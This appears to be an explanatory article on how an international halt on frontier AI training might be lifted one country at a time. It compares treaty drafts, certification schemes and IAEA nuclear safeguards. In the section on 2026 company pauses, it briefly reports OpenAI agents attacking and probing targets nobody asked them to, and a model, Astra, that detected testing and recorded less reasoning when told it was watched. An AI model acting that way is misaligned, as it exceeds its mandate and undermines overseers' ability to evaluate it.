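# Country-by-country qualification to resume frontier AI training

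## Halting frontier AI training and restarting it one country at a time

Country-by-country qualification is one possible way to end an international halt on training the most capable AI models. Each state would regain the right to train such models once a review found its regulator, safeguards and openness to inspection adequate. The halt would still bind states that had not passed. As of December 2026, there is no international halt, and no government operates such a scheme.

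In 2023, a group of forecasters and activists who all thought AI was dangerous debated what they called a pause. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Pause For Thought* (2023), a blogger's account of the debate, they roughly agreed on what a successful halt would contain. They disagreed about whether it could work, whether it would do any good, and when to lift it.

### What a halt would forbid

*Frontier training* means training general-purpose models at least as capable as the best existing ones. Developers first pretrain a model by repeatedly adjusting it until it predicts an enormous body of text well. Later, in reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, a grader scores the attempts, and the developer adjusts the model to make high-scoring attempts more likely. The result is a very large file of numbers, called the model's weights, and anyone who steals the file has the model.

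A law would struggle to use that definition, since nobody knows how capable a model is before it exists. Participants in the 2023 debate drew the line by computation, for example at the amount OpenAI had used to train GPT-4. Such a limit, called a *compute threshold*, is set in arithmetic operations, or FLOP. The total for a training run is the number of chips times the speed of each times the length of the run. Ten thousand chips, each running at 10^15 operations a second, would perform about 8.6 × 10^25 FLOP in a hundred days of continuous use. An inspector who knows the size of the data centre and the planned schedule can calculate the total before the run begins.

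Computation is only an input, and developers keep finding better methods, so the same number of operations tends to yield a better model over time. A fixed threshold would therefore let through more and more capable systems. Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief executive and president, prefer to measure the finished model. They argue in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, a statement of 30 November 2026, that perplexity, alongside other tests, is the most promising basis for shared thresholds. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text. A model that gives each correct next word a probability of one in ten has a perplexity of 10, and a better predictor scores lower. However, Nathan Lambert, who writes the AI newsletter Interconnects, argued on ChinaTalk's podcast *ModelTalk* that nobody can measure the frontier.

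Under the halt that the 2023 debaters had in mind, work on smaller models and new uses of existing ones would continue, perhaps under a licensing agency like the one that approves medicines in the United States. Participating governments would police their own companies by monitoring high-performance chips. They would put pressure on governments that stayed out through export bans on those chips and the usual diplomacy behind treaties. In 80,000 Hours' *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own* (2026), Luisa Rodriguez likewise tells a general audience that companies could stop building anything more powerful tomorrow and people would still use today's chatbots exactly as they do now.

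### Three ways to end one

The simplest way to end a halt is to set a date in advance. In a 2023 open letter, the nonprofit Future of Life Institute called for a six-month halt, but the organisers of that year's debate could not find anyone to defend it. One objection was that companies needed more than six months to prepare for their next big training run anyway. Another, which also applies to longer halts, is called *compute overhang*. Chips would keep improving during the halt, so developers would all resume at once with far more computing power, and capabilities would jump instead of rising gradually. States could instead end the halt when they jointly find that safety research has caught up, as some treaty drafts propose, but everyone would still restart at the same time.

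States could also raise the compute threshold in steps, say tenfold at a time, with a safety check before each rise. Some people in the industry already back similar systems, though as a way to slow companies down rather than to end a halt. Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, has floated a system of checkpoints. As NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI* describes it, a developer whose model reached a defined level of capability would have to show specific safety properties before going further. Altman and Brockman likewise want developers to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before they pass each successive capability threshold. In an international version, the same ceiling would apply in every country, whether it had an experienced regulator or no regulator at all.

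The remaining way is to let states out one at a time. *Qualification*, as the term is used from here on, is the status that lets one state resume frontier training while the halt still binds the others. A *judging body* grants it after a *readiness review*, and the state has to pass all three of the review's tests:

- *Domestic oversight* covers the state's own laws, regulator and enforcement over AI developers. A regulator that can read a company's safety report but cannot stop a training run would presumably fail.
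- *AI safeguards* are the protective measures on models and their weights: security against theft, testing, and containment of models that act on their own.
- *Verification access* is what outsiders may see and inspect in order to check the state's claims about its training, from chip counts to the logs of a run.

The tests are separate because a state can do well on one and badly on another. A country might have careful companies but no law that binds them, or a strict regulator that refuses to admit foreign inspectors. Qualification applies to the state, so even a careful company could not resume training until its own state had qualified, and it would then train under that state's regulator.

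Supporters of this design would argue first that it is fairer to states that are prepared. If all states must restart together, the least ready one determines the date, and a government that wanted to prolong the halt could do so by delaying its own preparations. Their other main argument is that separate qualification gives states more reason to build a regulator early. A state gains little from doing so under a common restart, because its own reforms barely move the date. If each state qualifies separately, its reforms bring forward its own restart, and a minister who wants money for inspectors can argue that hiring them would help the country resume training.

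The reward of an early restart also creates a problem, because the first state to resume training may gain a lead that its rivals cannot close. The order matters a great deal to the people involved. Amodei, for example, opposes any stop to AI development mainly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. Rivals of an early qualifier would therefore have strong reason to dispute the review or leave the halt.

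Advances by the leading AI developers also help those behind them. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* puts Chinese AI about six to seven months behind American AI, and estimates that the gap would be 13 to 14 months if Chinese developers could not follow so closely. They learn from the leaders' released models, published methods and stolen secrets. These are one analyst's estimates for a different scenario, in which the United States slows down alone. If they are roughly right, a state that qualified early would help others advance too, including some that had failed the review.

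Restarting training one country at a time raises the problem of who decides whether a state qualifies. A state has an obvious interest in passing its own review, its rivals have an interest in failing it, and a neutral body would need access that governments rarely give. Another problem is how a state would lose its qualification. *Suspension* would remove the status temporarily, while *revocation* would end it and require a new review. Either could stop the next training run, but neither would remove the weights of a model that the state's companies had already finished, so a mistaken qualification is harder to undo than most licensing errors.

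### Company pauses in 2026

The steps taken so far are much smaller. A letter titled *Pacing the Frontier* appeared at the end of July 2026. Writing on ChinaTalk, Jasmine Sun described it as the start of the events that made AI safety a mass political issue that autumn. In September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) took up the phrase and linked to the letter's website. Amodei was reacting partly to a July incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's AI agents attacked targets that nobody had asked them to attack, including Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

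Amodei said explicitly that pacing does not mean halting. He wanted companies to take enough time to make their models safe, and outside evaluators to confirm that they had. Next would come common limits among companies in democracies, and then an attempt to coordinate with authoritarian governments. Altman made the same distinction that month, writing, "When we talk about 'pacing', we do not mean 'stopping'," according to Free Press Journal's *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'*.

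OpenAI had by then stopped some of its own work. In August it announced a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on models it meant to deploy, while it hardened its research environments and extended its monitoring, as PYMNTS's *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas* reported. Its largest planned frontier run stayed on hold longer, until 28 August, according to OpenAI's September post *Path to Astra*.

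80,000 Hours reports that outside testers told OpenAI they could not tell whether Astra, its new flagship model, was safe, and that OpenAI released it anyway. According to the podcast, Astra recognized around half the time that it was being tested, and it wrote down much less of its reasoning when testers told it that someone was reading. The podcast argues for regulation and condenses the testers' findings into a few lines. Releasing a model is also a separate decision from restarting a training run, but OpenAI made both decisions, and nobody else had the power to overrule it.

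A wider company pause followed in September, when OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models. The Associated Press reported that month, in *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites*, that the company would resume once it was confident it had additional safeguards in place. In their November statement, Altman and Brockman refer to the pause in the past tense, describe it as having come at "a real competitive cost", and give no date for a restart. They also complain that OpenAI has to make such decisions without knowing whether other developers hold themselves to comparable standards.

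Altman has said that before a reinforcement learning run that it expects to raise a model's capabilities substantially, OpenAI now writes a *safety case*, an explicit argument that the run is safe. He also welcomed the idea of independent auditors. Until such auditors have some say over the outcome, the developer both writes the argument and decides whether to accept it.

Amodei announced in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (30 November 2026) that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. He called six weeks substantial in an industry where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. No incident prompted the delay, according to *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, an Associated Press story published by WPXI, and Anthropic will extend it if the company is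 not satisfied with its progress by January.

The company has also held back the general release of new frontier models, as Scripps News reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. It will wait 14 days before using a newly trained model in research on more capable successors.

The work done during the six weeks gives some idea of what a readiness review might check under the heading of AI safeguards. Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* reports that dozens of technical staff have already moved to alignment (making models behave as people intend), security and monitoring, with more than 100 to follow. It also lists restricted computing clusters that make the weights harder to steal and repairs to more than 18,000 internal security flaws. Smaller-scale research continues meanwhile, and Amodei admitted that it will make up for part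 of the lost time, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026).

*Same Song, New Ticker*, a critic's newsletter from Tech Trenches, questions whether outsiders could verify any of this. Nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see the day pretraining starts, and the company alone decides when the work is good enough. The newsletter does accept that something changed. Anthropic's stock market listing filing, dated 26 October, had already mentioned a delay of more than a month. A false statement there carries legal risk, so securities law was the only outside check on the dates.

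Anthropic has given more access than this. It invited METR, a Californian nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, to review internal data and interview staff, and METR estimated that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Zvi Mowshowitz thinks that developers have given evaluators less than the employee-like access they promised, partly because they have trade secrets to protect. If a company hesitates to open up to a friendly nonprofit from its own country, a government will probably hesitate more to admit foreign inspectors.

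Amodei still regards stopping or pausing AI development as "both infeasible and undesirable". He does want someone other than the companies to judge readiness, and his outline for American legislation would let regulators block training runs as well as product launches if they found the risk unacceptable. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) reports that Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to outlaw superintelligent AI permanently. Neither Amodei's outline nor the bill is law.

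## AI proposals that certify countries, and treaty drafts that lift a halt for everyone

Amodei's outline would let American regulators decide whether an American company could start a training run, so other governments would have to decide whether to trust those regulators. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposed that a new international body examine how each country regulates AI and certify the countries that meet a common standard. Its twelve authors were mostly academics, and two worked at Microsoft.

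The plan assumes that companies continue to train frontier models under licence, and it was not designed to end a halt. Certification mainly determines which countries can trade freely in AI. The plan also leaves out military and intelligence systems, where its authors expected slower progress. A halt with the same gap would let a state continue frontier training inside its defence ministry. Still, the plan explains in some detail how outsiders might judge a whole country instead of its companies, and any country-by-country restart would also require judging whole countries.

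### Certifying a country's regulator

Trager and his co-authors call the new body the International AI Organization, or IAIO, and their approach *jurisdictional certification*. The IAIO would check whether a country had written the international standards into its own law and could reliably enforce them. A country with a strict law but only a few inspectors would probably fail. The reviewers would likely look at results as well as paperwork, as the Financial Action Task Force does when it reviews countries' money-laundering controls.

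The authors leave governments some freedom over how to meet the standards. In the version they sketch, each country would issue three kinds of licence:

- *Models.* A developer would need a licence to train a model with more than a set amount of computation, for example 10^24 FLOP. It would tell its national regulator beforehand what data, training procedures and hardware it planned to use. The regulator would be able to check that the run had taken place on the declared hardware, and would control access to the finished model.
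- *Companies.* A company that trained models above a set size would have to show that its systems were secure and that it had obeyed the rules in the past.
- *Data centres.* An operator with more than about 1,000 advanced chips would account for every chip it bought and report any customer that trained a frontier model. It could not sell computing power to an unlicensed company.

A company that wanted to train in secret would therefore need a data centre willing to risk its own licence. The company might try to split the run among several operators so that each saw only a small job, but the authors expect the reporting duty to help regulators notice.

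Certified countries would refuse to import products that relied on AI from uncertified countries, and could also stop selling those countries specialised chips and AI models. Trager and colleagues cite research by Steven Hoffman and colleagues, who found that treaties with a trade component were much more likely to have their intended effects. Part of the reason may be that governments prefer to attach trade rules to commitments they already intend to keep.

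In a stronger version of the plan, a country could keep its certificate only if its own law contained these trade limits. Suppose Brazil lost its certificate. Under an ordinary treaty, the French government would have to choose to cut off the trade, upset French exporters and hope that other governments did the same. Each government would prefer to leave the job to the others. Under the stronger version, French law would already ban the trade, and France could lose its own certificate if it repealed the ban. Governments that wanted to spare Brazil would have to agree to change the international rules.

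The paper acknowledges that this version would be harder to launch, because the founding states would have to commit to more at the start. It would also depend heavily on a few large markets. If one left, others might follow, and the agreement could shrink to its weaker form or collapse. The most obvious of these markets are the United States and China, whose frontier training also matters most.

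### Who would see inside the companies

In the leading countries, national regulators would license and inspect AI developers and tell the IAIO how the national system worked. IAIO staff would not normally inspect developers there. The proposal calls the national regulators a "firewall".

Their main reason is that a thorough inspection of a frontier system would probably expose the developer's algorithms, data methods and training settings. They think this knowledge would be likely to spread, possibly to rival governments, if an international body did the inspecting. They add that a national regulator could respond quickly to a violation, whereas an agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) would have to refer the case to the UN Security Council, where the great powers often disagree.

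They concede that the firewall would not stop every leak, because the IAIO would need some technical knowledge to write its standards. Suppose an American company found a way to train the same model with a tenth of the computation. The compute threshold should then fall, but explaining why to the IAIO would risk revealing the method to Washington's competitors. Some standards avoid this problem. For example, testers can check whether a model gives instructions for a terrorist attack without knowing much about how the developer trained it. Regulators might also estimate how efficient the newest methods are from a model's training computation and test scores, without seeing the methods.

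For the remaining cases, the authors suggest copying how the IAEA handles tips from intelligence services, with non-disclosure agreements and private briefings for the director general and a few trusted staff. They expect leading states to withhold information in some cases anyway, even when sharing it would benefit the public.

Another drawback of the firewall is that the United States and China would inspect their own companies. After a halt, rivals would have to take the American regulator's word that American training was safe. Trager and colleagues cite Hans Blix, a former head of the IAEA, who compared his inspectors to the companies that check lifts and said a certificate signed by the building's owner would be less convincing. They use the remark to support an optional service in which the IAIO would inspect companies on behalf of small countries that cannot afford a regulator, but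 it applies at least as well to the United States and China. The plan would test domestic oversight fairly well but provide very little verification access.

### Belfield's limit on chip imports

In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2024), Haydn Belfield, a researcher at Cambridge, proposes an International AI Agency that would certify national rules for frontier AI. The main incentive would be chip access, since a separate Secure Chips Agreement would bar states without certified rules from importing advanced chips. He thinks this limit could work because many steps of the AI supply chain have only one to three companies. By comparison, between 6 and 59 manufacturers worldwide make each of the goods that the main group of nuclear exporters controls.

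National rules would tighten over time. Companies would at first notify the regulator of planned frontier runs. Later they might need its approval, which it should withhold unless it is assured that the risks are low. They would also have to protect their models' weights better. Belfield wrote that in 2024 no company met the third of five security levels defined by the research organisation RAND, so none could be expected to stop a criminal syndicate or a dishonest employee. A readiness review that required that level of security would have failed every country at the time.

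One of the checks he describes would let an outside auditor verify some things without seeing a company's secrets. The auditor would send a cryptographic challenge to randomly chosen chips. A chip that failed to answer in time might be busy with an undeclared training run. The auditor would learn nothing about the computation itself, and the check would cover only chips the auditor knew existed.

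An import ban would do little to a state that made its own advanced chips or had already stockpiled them. Belfield also says his proposals would be much less compelling if frontier AI no longer needed enormous amounts of computation. He expects the institutions to take years or decades to build. He would like an American-led partnership of allied governments and companies to take over frontier training. If that happened, a certified country outside the partnership might be able to buy chips but have no frontier training of its own.

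### The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft

Trager's group and Belfield would regulate frontier training. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American nonprofit, wants to stop it, possibly for decades. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, work there and fear that AI far more capable than people could cause human extinction. Their draft treaty creates a coalition led by the United States and China, and sorts training runs by size:

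- Below 10^22 FLOP, a developer needs no permission. Sixteen Nvidia H100 chips, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would take roughly a week to reach this limit.
- Between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, the state must report the run before it starts and give access to the training code and data. American and Chinese inspectors at the site must both approve it in writing, and the developer may use only techniques on an approved list.
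- Above 10^24 FLOP, the treaty bans training. The same sixteen chips would need about two years to get there.

The upper limit is the same figure that Trager and colleagues suggested as the threshold for requiring a licence, and it is low. The hundred-day run on ten thousand chips described earlier would use about 86 times as much computation, and DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model released in 2024, used about three times as much. A separate limit of 10^23 FLOP covers further training of models that existed before the treaty. The weights of many of these models are already public, so governments cannot stop people from using them, but they could stop anyone from improving them substantially.

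A state that discovers a run above the limits must stop it and report it to the Coalition Technical Body, the draft treaty's expert staff, and can resume it only with that body's approval. This provision looks more like permission to restart than any other in the draft, but it applies to a single run, and the draft does not make approval depend on the quality of the state's regulator. The technical body can also allow larger runs for activities it considers safe, such as medical technology or self-driving vehicles. The United States and China can each veto the body's decisions.

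The version of *Article IV* on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book about superintelligence, keeps the same limits but loosens the procedure. A developer can go ahead with a run in the middle band if the international agency does not answer within 30 days, although the agency can extend the deadline. Exceptions need two-thirds of the Executive Council, so a single opponent could be outvoted on a larger council. If members had vetoes, China and the United States could each block every exception the other wanted.

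The draft by Scher and colleagues gives outsiders far more verification access than the IAIO plan. Within 120 days of the treaty taking effect, states must move every cluster more powerful than sixteen H100s into facilities that inspectors can visit. The coalition can also search suspicious sites through *challenge inspections*, up to 20 per country each year, and the host must grant access within 24 hours. However, each challenge inspection needs the consensus of the Executive Council, whose first two members are the United States and China. As written, either could block a search of its own territory, leaving the other to rely on spies and satellites.

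Scher and colleagues leave the conditions for ending the halt open to debate. They suggest that these may include:

- years of success in solving problems of alignment;
- agreement among experts that the methods would work on superintelligence;
- strong controls on misuse and on the spread of dangerous models;
- a single AI development project under global monitoring.

Governments might add conditions on unemployment or the concentration of power. A state could help meet these conditions, but it could not meet them by reforming its own regulator, and meeting them would lift the halt for every country.

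The authors also give a reason to reject country-by-country restarts altogether. They write that nobody, "including regulators or an international standards body", knows how to align a superintelligence. If they are right, a readiness review would have no adequate standard to test against, and even a country with excellent inspectors should fail. Supporters of qualification have to believe that the danger comes largely from carelessness, weak security or missing laws, which a good government can fix. People who disagree about that will disagree about the scheme, however good the review is.

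Another argument is that letting qualified countries resume could weaken the halt in countries still waiting. Better algorithms have historically cut the computation needed for a given capability by about a factor of three each year. After five years at that rate, a training run of 10^24 FLOP would produce a model that now takes about 2.4 × 10^26 FLOP. The draft therefore restricts research on training methods as well as training. A country that qualified would presumably let its researchers resume that work. Once their methods spread, developers elsewhere could build stronger models while staying under the limit.

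### Stopping one model at a time

The Conditional AI Safety Treaty would allow training until an auditor objected. Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025) proposed it in *International Agreements on AI Safety* after reviewing other drafts, which differed widely even on the compute threshold at which regulation should begin. The lowest they found was 10^21 FLOP, and the highest among the international proposals was 10^25, ten thousand times as much.

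The proposal would let *AI safety institutes*, the government bodies that test advanced models in Britain, the United States, Japan and several other places, set the threshold. The institutes would examine each model above it at intervals during development, with more access than ordinary users have. Accredited private firms could audit the developer's security and management. If the institutes found that a model posed an unacceptable risk, the states in the treaty would have to ensure that its development stopped. The proposal calls for the United States and China to take part and would ideally cover military models too.

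The treaty provides a public body with technical staff and the authority to say no, which a readiness review would need. It sets no separate test for restarting. Presumably the developer would have to convince the institute that the risk was gone, perhaps with a safety case like the ones OpenAI now writes for itself.

Two weaknesses would carry over into any review of countries. Scholefield and colleagues report that an institute may get deep access only to models from its own country, so institutes would have to accept each other's results. A French official would then depend on the American institute's judgment of an American model, much as under the IAIO's firewall. The tests are also immature. The British institute has said that its evaluations cannot certify a system as safe, and the difficulty that outside testers had with OpenAI's Astra in 2026 suggests that certifying safety has not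 become easier. A body that relied heavily on test results would probably pass some countries by mistake.

### How a halt might end

Most writers on halts have focused on the restrictions and said little about lifting them. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, looked for precedents in eight cases, including nuclear arms treaties, the ban on biological weapons, the 1922 Washington Naval Treaty, the Paris Agreement and the ozone agreements. None set criteria that, once met, would end the treaty entirely. The texts mainly deal with countries that want to leave before the treaty has achieved its purpose.

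Some arms control treaties included rules for when they would end. The 1991 Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union was to run for 15 years, with a possible five-year extension. Under the Washington Naval Treaty, the whole agreement would end within two years of any one country's notice of termination, which Japan gave. These rules are easy to apply, but they depend on the calendar or on one government's wishes, and neither is evidence that AI has become safer.

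Finke distinguishes between a *termination condition*, which ends an agreement, and a *relaxation condition*, which loosens it, for example by raising the compute threshold. He then assesses seven possible conditions. A condition is accurate if it tracks the real danger even when companies or governments try to manipulate it, and verifiable if everyone can tell whether the parties have met it. Finke also considers how much freedom each condition leaves states to change their minds, and whether earlier treaties offer a successful example.

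| Condition for loosening the halt | Accuracy | Verifiability | Sovereignty | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None stated | Medium | High | Low | Medium |
| Fixed time limit | Low | High | Medium | High |
| A state withdraws over extraordinary events | Low | Low | High | Medium |
| No serious AI incidents | Medium | High | Medium | Low |
| A global AI project exists | Medium | High | Low | Low |
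| Progress in safety and preparedness | High | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Leave the conditions to be written later | Not graded | Not graded | High | Medium |

The grades are one author's judgments, not derived from data, but they show a plausible trade-off. Only progress in safety and preparedness scores high on accuracy, and a council of experts might have to decide whether that progress was sufficient. Governments might weigh the risks differently from the council and resent being bound by it. Counting incidents is easier, but someone who wanted to prolong the halt could cause a few. A period without incidents would also be weak evidence about larger models, because the halt would have prevented anyone from building them.

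Finke recommends a five-year halt, during which a new organisation would propose conditions for resuming development. These would have to cover AI systems that escape control, catastrophic misuse and severe social disruption. The signatories would then have to agree to the conditions. If they failed to agree, they could extend the agreement for two years or end it. The deadline might push governments to negotiate, but it also gives a government that wants to resume training a reason to reject every proposal and then refuse the extension.

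Under Finke's plan, a state could also withdraw after four months' notice if extraordinary events justified it. He has in mind a country outside the agreement suddenly acquiring enough chips to catch up. Four months is about the shortest time in which anyone has built a frontier data centre. Like qualification, withdrawal would let one state resume training while others stayed bound, but that state would judge its own reasons for leaving, and nobody would check its regulator or security first. Finke would leave the clause out if there were no serious rival outside the agreement.

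A variation of his plan lets a chosen group of signatories approve the move to the next phase, so that one reluctant government could not hold up the rest. Everyone would still move together. He also suggests that each signatory submit a report on its preparations for advanced AI, which comes closer to judging countries individually, but one late report could still keep every country waiting.

### One international site instead of many qualified countries

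The global project in Finke's table would avoid choosing between countries. Governments would allow frontier training only at one institution they run jointly, and keep the limits on everyone else. Scholefield and colleagues describe several earlier versions. In one, by Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil, a Multinational AGI Consortium would develop models trained with more than 10^24 FLOP. A recent proposal for a "hardwired pause" also relies on internationally governed research sites.

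Supporters of a joint international project could point out that no country would get a head start and inspectors could concentrate on one institution. The project would still need its own test of when to train something larger. Finke thinks the project would take perhaps unprecedented cooperation and might become powerful compared with any single member. Scholefield and colleagues would not exempt an international institute from their rules. If the treaty required a particular state to join before the limits could loosen, that state could prolong the halt by not joining.

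The chips and weights would have to be kept in some country, and its government could seize them. Members would want to know about the host's laws, security and openness to inspection before agreeing to the site, so they would end up doing something like a readiness review of at least one country.

### What a country-by-country scheme would still need

The proposals differ most in what has to pass and what a pass allows.

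| Proposal | What has to pass | Who decides | What a pass allows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trager and colleagues | A country's laws and enforcement | International AI Organization | Free trade in AI products, and possibly chips |
| Belfield | A country's rules for frontier AI | International AI Agency | Imports of advanced chips |
| Scher and colleagues | Safety research and controls worldwide | The coalition, with American and Chinese vetoes | Training above the limit, for everyone |
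| Scholefield and colleagues | One model above the threshold | AI safety institutes | Further work on that model |
| Finke | Conditions that a new organisation proposes | The signatories | A higher limit for everyone |

None of these proposals or drafts lets one state resume frontier training after a review while the halt still binds the others. Someone could try to build such a scheme from the IAIO's review of domestic oversight, the safety institutes' audits and the inspections in the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft. But the IAIO proposal keeps foreigners out of leading companies to protect secrets, while the Institute's draft puts American and Chinese inspectors beside the computers because the two governments do not trust each other. Anyone designing the scheme would have to choose between these approaches, and the choice would be harder than in either plan because a newly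 qualified government would have newer secrets to protect and its rivals would have more reason to insist on seeing them.

The penalties would also need rewriting. Under the Institute's draft, a state may sabotage or bomb data centres in another country as a last resort, if it has credible evidence that the country is trying to build superintelligence in breach of the treaty. The draft presumes that any AI development beyond the limits has that aim unless the technical body has authorised it. Qualification would have to count as authorisation, and other governments would need a quick way to check what it covered. Otherwise they might mistake a lawful training run for an attempt to break the treaty.

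Companies would also be a problem, because they can relocate more easily than states can reform. A developer from a country that had failed its review could open an office in one that had passed and train its next model there. Trager and colleagues' data-centre licence would at least let the host country's regulator see who the customer was. Someone would still have to decide whether the developer could send the trained weights back to its home country.

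## Nuclear safeguards: how the IAEA reaches its "broader conclusion" about a state

The IAEA already judges countries one by one, and has spent decades checking what they do with nuclear material. Its inspectors visit nuclear sites around the world, and its staff in Vienna report each year on every state they inspect. The best result a state can get is the *broader conclusion*, a finding that all its nuclear material, declared or not, remained in peaceful activities. The agency calls the accounting and inspections behind this finding *nuclear safeguards*. They are meant to stop governments from secretly making weapons and have little to do with preventing reactor accidents.

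### Why Iraq changed the inspections

Almost every country without nuclear weapons has promised in the Non-Proliferation Treaty not to acquire them. Each must also sign a *comprehensive safeguards agreement*, under which it reports its nuclear material to the IAEA and lets inspectors check the figures. If a storage site starts the year with 100 kilograms of plutonium, receives 20 and ships out 30, it should then hold 90. If inspectors find only 82, they need to know where the other eight went, because the IAEA thinks roughly that much could be enough for a bomb.

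Iraq had such an agreement, and inspectors regularly visited the sites it had declared. After the Gulf War in 1991, they discovered that Iraq had also been running a large secret programme to enrich uranium for weapons. They had little warning from the accounts because the secret work never appeared in them.

A state's declaration is *correct* if everything in it is accurate, and *complete* if it leaves nothing out. Inspectors can check correctness by visiting the places the declaration lists. To check completeness, they also have to look for places it doesn't list.

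According to the IAEA's *Safeguards Statement for 2023* (2024), Syria's declared nuclear material remained in peaceful activities that year, but the agency still thought it very likely that a building destroyed in 2007 had been a nuclear reactor that Syria should have declared. A state under an AI halt could mislead inspectors in the same way, by accurately reporting every run at its known data centres while training a frontier model somewhere else.

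The IAEA has published an annual statement of its findings since 1979. *IAEA Safeguards Reaching Safeguards Conclusions*, a guide from the American nonprofit NTI, links changes in the statement's wording to the discovery of undeclared nuclear activities in Iraq and North Korea. Between 1991 and 1993 the IAEA's 35-government Board of Governors asked the director general to verify that states' declarations were complete as well as correct (IAEA 2013). By September 1992 the main aim of the reforms was to detect undeclared activities and get access to them, according to the IAEA's *Strengthening of the Safeguards System* (1992).

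Governments took several years to agree on the details. A committee of the Board was still reporting on the reforms in the IAEA's *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of the Safeguards System* (1996). The Board approved the standard text of a second agreement, the *Additional Protocol*, in 1997, six years after the discovery in Iraq had convinced most people that the old inspections were inadequate.

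### What the Additional Protocol adds

The IAEA maintains that it always had the legal authority to check whether a state's declaration was complete, but it had few tools for doing so. Under the Additional Protocol, a state also reports activities that involve no nuclear material, such as making parts for centrifuges that enrich uranium. Inspectors can visit places beyond the declared facilities, often with 24 hours' notice, and wipe surfaces to collect microscopic particles.

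Inspectors have used these methods in Iran, where they found particles of processed uranium at several places that the government had never declared. The director general concluded that Iran had run an undeclared nuclear programme there until the early 2000s. In June 2025 the Board complained that Iran had repeatedly failed to give technically credible explanations for the particles. The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *NPT Briefing Book 2026* (2026) reprints the resolution. It also mentions Iranian efforts to clean the sites before inspectors could examine them.

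The additional protocol is voluntary. By June 2025, 47 of the 191 states with safeguards agreements had not brought one into force, according to the IAEA's *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (2025). Iran applied one under its 2015 nuclear deal but stopped in February 2021. A readiness review could require similar access for inspectors before a country restarts frontier training, which would give governments a stronger reason to accept it than they have under the nuclear system.

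### From evidence to a finding

For each state, the IAEA forms a *state evaluation group* from the staff of its safeguards department. The group compares several kinds of information:

- what the state has reported under its agreements, including its answers to follow-up questions;
- what inspectors have found in the country and what analysts have found at headquarters;
- information from elsewhere, such as news reports, satellite images and tips from other governments.

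The group looks mainly for inconsistencies. For example, if a country that claimed to have no enrichment plant bought equipment used mostly for enrichment, the staff would want to know why. They also check whether inspectors got the access they were entitled to.

A state can receive the broader conclusion only if its comprehensive safeguards agreement and additional protocol are both in force and the IAEA has finished evaluating the state. The staff must have found no sign that the state diverted declared nuclear material, made undeclared material at a declared site, or had undeclared material or activities anywhere else. The conclusion therefore depends partly on how likely inspectors are to notice such signs. A state can lack the conclusion without being under suspicion, because its evaluation may be unfinished.

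IAEA staff reach the broader conclusion themselves. The director general reports it to the Board of Governors, usually the following June, and the Board normally takes note of the report and allows the agency to publish a summary. Governments do not vote on whether a state such as Poland should keep its conclusion. They become more involved when the staff report a serious problem, as happened with Iran.

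National nuclear authorities matter to the process, but the broader conclusion does not certify them. The IAEA reported for 2023 that some states still had no proper system for tracking nuclear material, and that some national authorities lacked legal powers or independence from the plants they oversee. In 2024 Bangladesh and Ghana joined an IAEA programme that helps states improve in these areas, although both already had the broader conclusion for 2023. A readiness review copied from the IAEA would therefore test verification access fairly thoroughly but could pass a country with a weak regulator.

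### How many states have the conclusion

IAEA inspectors carried out more than 3,000 checks in 2024 at over 1,300 sites. The IAEA applied nuclear safeguards in 190 states that year, with these results:

| Type of state | Number | What the IAEA concluded for 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Both agreements, evaluation complete | 75 | All nuclear material remained in peaceful activities |
| Both agreements, evaluation unfinished | 61 | Declared nuclear material did |
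| Comprehensive agreement only | 31 | Declared nuclear material did |
| Using an outdated exemption for small programmes | 15 | No conclusion |
| India, Israel and Pakistan | 3 | The particular items under nuclear safeguards did |
| The five recognised nuclear-weapon states | 5 | Material at selected facilities did, or left under the agreed rules |

The totals changed little the next year. The European Union's *EU Statement on Agenda item 5(c)* (2026) reports that 75 states had the conclusion for 2025 and that evaluations were still under way for another 63 that had both agreements. The IAEA could not reach a conclusion about nuclear material that Iran had previously declared at several facilities.

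The exemption in the table is called the *small quantities protocol*. It dates from 1974 and spares states with little or no nuclear material most of the usual inspections. The original text also suspended the duty to give the IAEA a first inventory, so the agency had no good way to confirm that a state was as inactive as it claimed. The Board decided in 2005 that this was a weakness and approved a stricter text, but each state had to agree to the change. Thirteen states were still using the old version in June 2025.

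An AI agreement might well exempt countries with very few advanced chips, because inspecting all of them would cost a lot and find little. Experience with nuclear safeguards suggests giving any such exemption an expiry date, so that governments do not have to persuade each country to give it up.

### Lighter inspection, and no licence

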